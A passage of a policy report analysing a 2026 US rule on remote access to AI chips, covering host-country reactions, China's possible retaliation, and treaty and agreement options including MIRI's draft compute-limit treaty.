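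The property consultant Samuel Tan told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. One anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project was more pessimistic, giving the opinion that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". The manager explained that operators sign up early for large amounts of electricity to fix the price, even though they may pay a penalty for not using it. So some of the lost capacity may have been speculative from the start.

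The clearest share-price evidence comes from YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia partner. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, about US$1.3 billion, in the week of 10 November as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. The shares fell before the rule, so the loss mostly reflects the risk of depending on one suspect tenant.

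On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US rule on AI chips and said it would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to ask US officials how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, and then inform all 117 projects. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally.

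After the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This went beyond the US blacklist, which does not forbid landlords from renting them space. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported four days before the rule that Malaysia was also considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could give the government information about end users that it now lacks.

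### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore responded within hours with a joint statement from two ministries that neither endorsed nor criticised the rule. The ministries said they were studying it, talking to affected companies and discussing with US officials how to keep "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They added that they did not condone companies using a Singapore connection to get around other countries' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

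The same day, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore and the United States still had a strong basis for cooperation. Singapore's sharper complaint was about law enforcement. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that the home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. That matters for the rule because BIS will need help from Singapore's police and company registers to find out who is behind a tenant.

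On 18 November, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The agreement commits them to further talks but does not exempt any Singapore company from the licence requirement.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a hub for moving American goods to China, and would examine data centres more closely. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also reports that Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without their chips.

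Brazil is less connected to the Megaspeed case but also attracts Chinese demand. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is based in Beijing, plans a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Ranking videos there would probably qualify for the recommender exception to the remote access licence, but a Brazilian company that bought the chips to host this work would still need the separate country licence.

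The five governments have little reason to confront the United States while their companies are waiting for licences, so their public cooperation is weak evidence that they consider the rule fair.

### Europe and the Gulf

European governments have less to object to than they did in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule put many EU members under national quotas, and the European Commission publicly protested. The remote access rule has no quotas and no country licence for Europe, so it affects only providers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese AI companies.

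The Gulf states already needed US licences for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Limits on Chinese tenants are a smaller change for companies whose purchases already carry such conditions than for a Malaysian operator that could previously buy chips freely.

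### Which companies gain and lose

The rule divides the costs mainly by where a company's ultimate parent is based. The table shows the position in the five listed countries.

| Company | New chips | Large Chinese AI customers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud providers | No country licence if the supplier reports | Licence needed | Loses some tenants but gains an advantage over local rivals |
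| US specialist in renting AI chips | The same | Licence needed | The same advantage, but fewer other customers to fall back on |
| Asian operator | Licence needed, whoever the customer is | Licence needed | Delays for all its business as well as lost tenants |
| Chip maker | Needs licences for many sales | Depends on its buyers' licences | Small loss while other buyers want the chips |

Garekar describes the result as a two-tier system, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A Malaysian bank that wants to rent chips from a local provider may find that an American one can install them months earlier, even though neither has Chinese tenants. Such delays could permanently move ordinary customers to American companies.

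Providers have roughly $16 billion a year in rental revenue at stake if 87% of the 1.03 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's central estimate are outside the United States and rent for an assumed $2 per chip-hour. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates give about $9 billion and $27 billion.

Providers will probably lose much less than this. BIS may grant some licences, some customers will stay under the limit, and recommender systems are exempt. Providers can also rent the chips to other customers. A banker told Teoh that data-centre companies still reported more demand than supply, so an operator that already owns chips might lose only a few weeks' rent and perhaps have to accept a lower price. An operator that has not yet bought its chips could be worse off if it was counting on a Chinese customer's deposit to pay for them, as Megaspeed apparently did with Alibaba's subsidiary.

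The rule affects companies that rent out buildings and power more slowly, because they sign leases years ahead. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, told reporters on 17 November that "It's still an interim rule", according to Ang. The rule's interim status gives companies a reason not to start new projects, though it may also be a reason to wait before cancelling existing ones.

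While chips are scarce, chip makers can sell to buyers elsewhere, so they object more to rules that shrink the whole market. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) attacked the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide restrictions and "onerous licensing requirements". The remote access rule requires far fewer licences. Nvidia's share price in November 2026 is a poor measure of that rule's cost, because Jensen Huang resigned only four days before it.

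### China's response so far

China's commerce ministry protested the day after the announcement. It said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for applying American law to dealings in other countries (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026).

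Two days later, President Xi hosted President Trump in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the leaders were friendly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

On 24 November, a day after the US government blacklisted Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The extension runs to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The move was conciliatory, since the blacklisting might easily have been a reason to let the suspension end. China kept its separate ban on supplying the US military with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Global Times' *China extends suspension of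 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing attribute the new controls to divisions inside the US administration, so they have an incentive to protect Xi's relationship with Trump and negotiate with friendlier officials. This fits China's restraint so far, but that restraint may not last. The trade truce expires on 10 January unless the two governments extend it.

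### How China could retaliate

China's other responses in 2026 suggest a pattern.

| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| May guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | A verbal protest in June |
| Adding Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and others to a Pentagon list of military companies | A ban on dual-use exports to ten US companies, and a ban on government purchases from 46 |
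| Restrictions on telecoms, drones, routers and other Chinese products | Sanctions on six US entities, tighter drone exports and a security review of imported printers and copiers |

Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports the verbal protest. The protest is the closest precedent because the May guidance also stopped Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through other countries.

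China's response to the Pentagon list was stronger but still limited. China Economic Review's *Tit for tat* (2026) describes the export ban as largely symbolic because the ten companies are in the defence industry and were unlikely to do business in China. Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American plans for a rare-earth supply independent of China. The purchasing ban covered subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and Raytheon, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026).

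In August China's commerce ministry described its measures as "overall restrained" and threatened more if the United States added restrictions (China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026)). China's June response came several weeks after the Pentagon updated its list, so China could still retaliate against the remote access rule despite its restraint in the first three weeks.

The most damaging precedent came in 2025, when China announced controls on rare earths about ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule. The controls covered even some foreign-made products with small amounts of Chinese material. Manufacturers of cars, electronics and weapons depend on these metals, and China refines most of the world's supply. Both governments suspended their measures that November, so China knows that pressure over mineral exports can get a BIS rule suspended.

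China could put much more pressure on the US government to give up the rule by restricting exports of rare earths than by restricting gallium and germanium. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce US output by about $3.4 billion. That would be a serious cost for makers of specialised chips and optical equipment, but a small one for the American economy.

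### Would customers switch to Chinese chips?

Critics argue that export controls push customers towards Chinese chips and clouds, so the United States loses sales and influence. For Chinese AI developers, that shift depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough chips.

China probably can't replace the chips its companies rent with domestic ones in the near future. By ChinaTalk's estimates, it would have to more than double its stock of Chinese-made chips to do so. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C performs roughly 80% as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so the plan amounted to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Chinese companies rent.

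These are estimates and plans, not production figures, and Huawei has competitors. But Chinese developers were already short of compute and would have bought many of these chips anyway. A new US rule can increase demand for them immediately, but a new chip factory takes years to build. In the meantime, developers that lose access to rented chips will mainly pay more, train less or look for smuggled chips.

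The critics have a stronger argument about the long run. A developer that can rent Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, but losing that access may lead it to do so, and the experience helps Huawei improve its products. But the rule only adds to the Chinese government's existing push for domestic chips. In 2025 China discouraged its companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, even though the US government was willing to allow those sales.

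Data centre operators outside China have their own reasons to hesitate before installing Huawei's AI chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules, so an operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia would take a large risk by installing them. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Huawei also has few chips to spare, because Chinese customers want more than it can make.

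The same shortage affects Chinese cloud companies abroad. Alibaba also wants Nvidia chips for its foreign data centres, but the headquarters requirement of 2023 already restricts it from buying them. The new rule also makes it harder to rent them from companies such as Megaspeed. Over the next year or two, the rule is therefore more likely to weaken Chinese clouds in South-East Asia than to send them customers. That could change if Huawei makes enough chips to supply foreign buyers while BIS is slow to license ordinary buyers.

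### Whether the cost is worth paying

One argument for the rule is that even a partly effective limit could matter, because rented chips make up a little over a third of China's compute by ChinaTalk's estimate. Providers can also find other tenants for most existing chips, and the main host governments have cooperated. Up to early December, China had responded only verbally. Much of the lost investment would have gone into data centres for the customers the rule is meant to restrict.

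Critics can reply that the benefit may be much smaller than a third. Chinese companies can still rent in the United States, and smuggled chips will become more valuable. The country licences also delay universities, banks and local cloud companies that have no Chinese customers. Because the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered and not on its record, it looks like protection for American business. That makes it harder to ask Malaysia or Singapore for inspections and company records on security grounds.

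The limit on Chinese AI customers is probably worth its drawbacks, but the country licences are harder to justify in their present form. A licence application lets BIS ask who will use the chips, but BIS could get the same information by exempting any operator that passed an audit and reported its large customers, wherever its parent company was based. Local companies would then have a reason to cooperate beyond the fear of losing their chip supply.

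This judgement about the limit itself would change if China revived its rare-earth controls. Carmakers and electronics companies would then bear much of the cost, and the US government would have to decide whether a limit with so many remaining gaps was worth it.

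## Agreements with other governments and treaty amendments

If the US government exempted data centres that passed an audit, it would need help from the host countries, because American inspectors have no right to enter a building in Johor. Host governments can also impose rules on providers that are hard to reach under US law, such as a Malaysian company that bought its chips years ago. Very little of this cooperation is based on binding agreements, and as of December 2026 no binding treaty sets a compute threshold.

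The closest equivalent to a compute threshold set by treaty is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which applies in 27 countries but is EU legislation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but it contains general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no compute limit.

Governments have no treaty limit on AI compute to amend. A government that wants its partners' rules to cover rented chips can try to change a shared export-control list, add a clause to a bilateral agreement, or negotiate a new treaty that its members can update quickly.

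### Declarations on AI and chips

On 15 November 2026, the day before BIS put the remote access rule on display, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but did not specify how they would carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

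Singapore is subject to the new licence requirement for chips even though it signed. The other four countries on BIS's list (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) did not sign.

The ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group that began in December 2025. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members, and reports criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused. One of its projects is a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama, for which the State Department offered up to $50 million. The system might help catch smugglers, but renting chips through the cloud involves no cargo to check. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

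In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). After the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

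None of these commitments limits compute. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), issued in Shenzhen, covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on a list of weapons and dual-use technologies that should need export licences. Thirty-three states founded it thirty years ago, according to its head of secretariat, Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*. A member proposes a change to the list, national experts discuss it during the year, and the annual plenary adopts it only if nobody objects. The list has no legal force, so each member then changes its own regulations, which can take several more months.

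Russia is a founding member and can therefore block any addition. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the list, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting their own controls. The other members cannot easily remove Russia because the Arrangement has no procedure for expelling members and, as WorldECR (2024) points out, Russia would not vote for its own removal.

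Even without Russia, the Arrangement would be a poor way to control rented chips. China, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand are not members. The list also covers only goods, software and technology, so adding AI chips to it would leave remote use uncontrolled, as US law did before November 2026. Members would first have to agree to a new kind of control that requires a licence for a remote customer's use of a listed chip.

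Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on guidance. At their 2025 plenary, they updated the guidelines on companies' internal compliance programmes. A future edition could advise exporters to ask whether a buyer will rent out the chips and to whom, though Russia would have to accept that too.

### Matching rules in a small group

States that cannot get consensus in Wassenaar can agree among themselves and each adopt the same control. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes such separate national controls as an early step towards a new regime. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment but did not publish its terms. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch controls on 1 September. The process took six to eight months, and Wassenaar's members probably could not have agreed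 on such controls at all.

In September 2024 BIS turned this approach into a standing offer. It imposed controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and a few other technologies, but exempted many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A country that adopts such controls can therefore trade more easily with the United States.

BIS could make the same offer for rented compute by dropping the country licence for any state that requires its own providers to identify large customers and get permission before renting to companies with a Chinese parent. This would address the weakest legal point of the remote access rule, which is the assertion of US jurisdiction over chips already abroad. A Malaysian law could regulate a rental in Malaysia directly, regardless of where the chips came from or when the provider bought them.

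Matching rules can fail because each state can repeal its own. A customer can also move to a country outside the group, so the group has to include most countries with enough electricity and chips to serve large customers. It helps at present that a country outside the group could have trouble getting new Nvidia chips.

### Bilateral chip and trade agreements

The United States has already put export controls into a trade agreement with one important host country, Malaysia. The Office of the US Trade Representative calls the October 2025 agreement "legally binding" in *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Article 5.2 of the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) commits Malaysia to cooperating on export controls and keeping its companies from undermining US controls.

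The US government could argue that this covers the remote access rule, because the rule is an export control. Malaysia could reply that renting out a chip is not an export. A clause naming remote access would settle the argument.

Malaysia's own controls leave the same gap. Since July 2025 the country has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance US-made AI chips, according to MLex's *Malaysia requires permit for export, transshipment, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). The requirement does not apply when a customer in Shanghai remotely uses a chip that stays in Johor.

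The agreement caused political difficulty in Malaysia. Within days of the signing, the trade ministry (MITI) published *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), whose first questions are whether Malaysia would have to follow US sanctions and whether Article 5.2 could undermine Malaysian sovereignty. The agreement also lost part of its basis in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs underlying the 19% rate offered to Malaysia.

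Access to chips is probably a more durable incentive than tariff relief, because BIS clearly has the power to grant or refuse it. The United States used this incentive with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The White House said then that the Emirates had promised to align their security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology.

An agreement covering renting would need to be more specific than either of these. It should identify customers by their ultimate parent company, and the host government should collect reports on large customers from all its providers and combine them. Inspectors from both countries should be able to visit at short notice. In return, the United States could lift the country licence for providers that comply.

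| Yardstick | Change to the Wassenaar list | Matching rules in a small group | Bilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least a year, and any member can stop it | Six to eight months in 2023 | Possibly months, if the incentive is large enough |
| Legal durability | Weak, because each state decides how to apply the list | Each state can repeal its own rule | Depends on both governments keeping the bargain |
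| Political cost | Low for members, since all must agree | China may retaliate against any member | Complaints about sovereignty in the host country |
| Effectiveness | None for renting without a new kind of control | Good inside the group, but customers can leave it | Good in one country if inspectors have access |
| Effects on providers and allies | Similar rules for members' companies | Some business moves to outsiders | Local providers could regain easier access to chips |

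### How treaties change

A multilateral treaty could put the same duties on many host countries at once. But customers and technology would change after negotiations ended, so the procedure for updating the treaty matters as much as the original limit.

Member states usually adopt an amendment, and each then ratifies it under its own constitution. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those states. If members amended a treaty on chip sales to cover remote access, and Malaysia ratified the change but Indonesia did not, customers could move from Malaysia to Indonesia.

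Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date for every member unless enough of them object first. The main treaty on safety at sea uses this procedure for most technical rules, and can exempt a state that objects. After the attacks of September 2001, its members adopted a new security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

Negotiators can also put numbers and lists in a technical annex, which members can change through a simpler procedure than the main text requires. The three precedents below show how much time this can save and what its limits are.

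The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They try for consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most developing and most developed members. The adjustment binds all members, including those who voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

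Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment. Members used both adjustment and amendment at the same meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment turned a 50% cut in the main group of chemicals into a complete phase-out and took effect in just over eight months. The amendment, which added other chemicals, took more than two years to take effect and bound only the states that had ratified it.

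Lowering a compute treaty's threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would resemble an adjustment, while extending a treaty on chip sales to cover rentals would resemble adding a chemical. Negotiators who want to be able to tighten rental limits quickly should therefore include remote access in the original text, even if the first limit is too high to affect anyone.

**Chemical Weapons Convention.** The convention lists chemicals in an annex, which members can change without ratification if the change is technical. The executive council first makes a recommendation. If no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after members are told. If a member objects, the full conference decides, and can do so by a two-thirds majority.

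In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which the annex did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018. After an objection, the conference approved them in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. This "light" procedure took about twenty months from the proposal, but the new entries then bound every member.

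**IAEA Additional Protocol.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build them. Its inspections originally focused on material and buildings that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the agency regularly visited.

The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. But each state has to accept its own protocol. The United States signed one in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it for two periods but never ratified it.

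The Iraqi case is a warning for any compute treaty that inspects only declared data centres, because a government that wanted to cheat would put its chips somewhere else. If states can later decline an inspection power, the ones that cause concern are the least likely to be bound by it.

| Change | Starting point | Took effect | Time | Who it bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Adopted June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months | All members |
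| Montreal amendment | Adopted June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 months | States that ratified |
| Chemical weapons annex | Proposed October 2018 | June 2020 | 20 months | All members |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Iraq's programme found in 1991 | Model approved in May 1997, then state by state | At least 6 years | States that accepted it |

### Senate consent or an executive agreement

A US president can make an international agreement as a treaty or as an executive agreement. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement relies on the president's existing powers, a statute or a simple majority vote in both houses of Congress. All of these can bind the United States equally under international law.

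Senate consent to treaties is slow and uncertain. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. The Senate approved a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27.

Senate approval also gives only limited protection against a change of president. President Trump took the United States out of a Senate-approved treaty on nuclear missiles in 2019 without asking the Senate. US participation in the Paris climate agreement, which President Obama joined by executive action, has been even less stable. The United States left, rejoined and left again within six years.

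Neither form removes the need for domestic law. A president could use an executive agreement to promise Malaysia an exemption from the country licence, because BIS can already grant one. But a promise to stop American companies from training large models at home would need a statute. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass an act in 1998 to apply the convention's rules to private companies.

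An executive agreement is the natural choice for a deal with one or two host countries on rented chips. A treaty that caps training inside the United States would need Congress anyway, so seeking the Senate's consent would add less delay.

### Draft treaties with compute limits

Several groups have drafted AI treaties for governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute, and borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a milder treaty that would allow training above a compute threshold under strict oversight, with audits of the models and information security.

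The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants no one to create AI far more capable than humans until it can be made safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

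Their limits are far below those in current law.

| Limit in the draft | What it would do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of existing models above this | A hundredth of the EU threshold |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this | A tenth of the EU threshold |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | BIS's limit of 12 million TPP is 47 times as high |

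Developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using them, because many are freely available and nobody could recall them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits.

The cluster limit reinforces the training limits because an unmonitored cluster could in theory break the ban, but only very slowly. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A data centre at BIS's limit could do it in about 39 days.

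The draft also prevents a developer from lowering its total by changing the number format. It counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Rented compute in the MIRI draft

The draft covers rented compute by monitoring the chips, regardless of who uses them. Any cluster above the limit in a member state must be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition's technical body. A Chinese developer that rented 2,000 H100s in Johor would face the same training limits as one that owned them in Shanghai, and inspectors could stop a prohibited run without knowing the developer's ultimate parent company.

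It also defines a cluster broadly. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between them are faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if their users have networked them to work on the same task. This would cover a customer that rents from several providers and coordinates the training itself, a case that the remote access rule's test of linked data centres might miss. Inspectors would still have to discover the connection between the chips.

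Member states would have 120 days to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would update a register of chips at least every 90 days. A large data centre could stay in place under private ownership, but the owner of 50 chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them over the internet. The agreement would therefore increase remote access while bringing it under supervision.

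Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, but could still rent them remote access to monitored chips. US policy before November 2026 also treated sales and remote access differently, but did not require monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban remote access for these countries too if necessary.

Allowing it makes sense only if monitoring can distinguish permitted work from prohibited training. The draft lists several methods, including cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running many finished models but not for training large ones. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

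A cloud provider's customers would lose much of their privacy under these rules. For each training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data for supervised examination. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A cloud company with hundreds of medium-sized customers could spend a large part of its time arranging these visits.

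### Inspections and revisions in the MIRI draft

A government that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection. The state being inspected would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 of these inspections a year. The procedure resembles the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the voting differs in an important way.

Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft instead requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A better rule would let the inspection proceed unless both objected.

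Even under the easier rule, governments might not request inspections. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, partly because a request is a serious public accusation. Routine visits are less confrontational, and the draft provides for continuous inspection at declared sites. It also lets both governments use their own intelligence services to look for undeclared sites.

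The procedure for changing the limits is much faster than in any of the three older treaties. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limits or the cluster size. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Other amendments would also take effect once the council reached consensus, without ratification by the remaining members.

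This would let the coalition close a newly discovered gap within a day. But Malaysia or Brazil would have to accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed, and many parliaments would refuse. The Montreal rule, which requires support from both developed and developing countries, would be slower but easier for host countries to accept. It could apply to lasting changes, with the 30-day power kept for emergencies.

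The enforcement provisions would be even harder to accept. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that had never joined, to prevent superintelligence. A state that left the agreement would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable.

### Can inspectors find the chips?

The draft is least convincing on small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, yet the draft sets its limit at 16 chips. Governments could use sales records, tax records and reports from employees, but they would probably miss some small clusters.

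One reply is that a few missed clusters may not matter, because a hidden group of 50 H100s would take many months to reach 10^24 FLOP. A government that wanted more computing power would have to hide and connect many more chips. The draft also protects employees who report violations and offers them asylum. The draft is therefore better at preventing a large secret project than at counting every chip.

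More efficient training weakens this reply every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then two years from now two H100s could do what 16 can do today. To address this, the draft proposes to ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, and to interview and monitor the people able to do it. This would be far more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and harder to verify because ideas take up no space and use no electricity.

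The designers know the draft treaty is costly. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting it says an ideal treaty would prevent the danger, allow verification and cost little, but that this one does not always do all three.

### Would China take part?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement. Interest has since grown, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' September meeting. But a channel for reporting incidents does not require either country to give up compute, and the two governments have not yet announced even an exchange of data about large training runs.

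Under the draft, members would normally approve chip sales to one another, so China could again buy, under inspection, the chips that US controls now deny it. China would also have the same veto as the United States. These are reasons for China to join and for many American politicians to refuse, since the United States would give up its lead in AI and its main way of keeping it.

China has no reason to join an agreement aimed only at rented compute if it would help the United States stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia. It might accept a neutral rule under which every host country reports training runs above a high threshold, whatever the customer's nationality. Such a rule would support safety thresholds like those of the EU and California, but it could not replace the remote access rule, which specifically targets Chinese companies.

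Host countries could agree to either kind of rule without China. The United States supplies most of the chips these countries want, so a group of chip suppliers and host countries could cover much of the rental market, though it could not limit training inside China.

### Would a treaty arrive in time?

Arms-control treaties often take many years. START I, the first treaty on reducing long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation and another three to enter into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years after signature to enter into force. If a compute treaty took four years and training became three times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 by the time the treaty applied, barely above the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft.

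Negotiators could lower the draft's limits just before signature, but by then far more chips would exist, and the cluster limit might have to fall to the level of a good home computer. Delay therefore makes verification harder even if the treaty's text is up to date.

Agreements between two governments can be faster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and it took effect less than six months later, although they had been negotiating on and off since 1981. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it, as far as their own laws allow.

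Some readers worry more about how a halt would end. In *New report*, an online discussion of the draft, one complaint is that the draft has no exit plan, and one reply is that its governing body could change the rules as knowledge improved. The draft does suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe. But both governments on the council would have to agree that they had been met, so either could keep the limits in force.

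Scher and colleagues propose building their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. In a modest first stage for rented compute, a few host countries could require providers to report customers that use more than an agreed number of chip-hours. Each country could then combine its reports and exchange the totals with the others. The countries could start by executive agreement and put the reporting threshold in an annex that officials review every six months. If they later wanted a treaty limit, they would already know how many customers it would affect.

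## Voluntary commitments and moratoria

A cloud provider can report its largest customers, or turn some of them away, without waiting for a law or an agreement between governments. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, but few concern rented chips.

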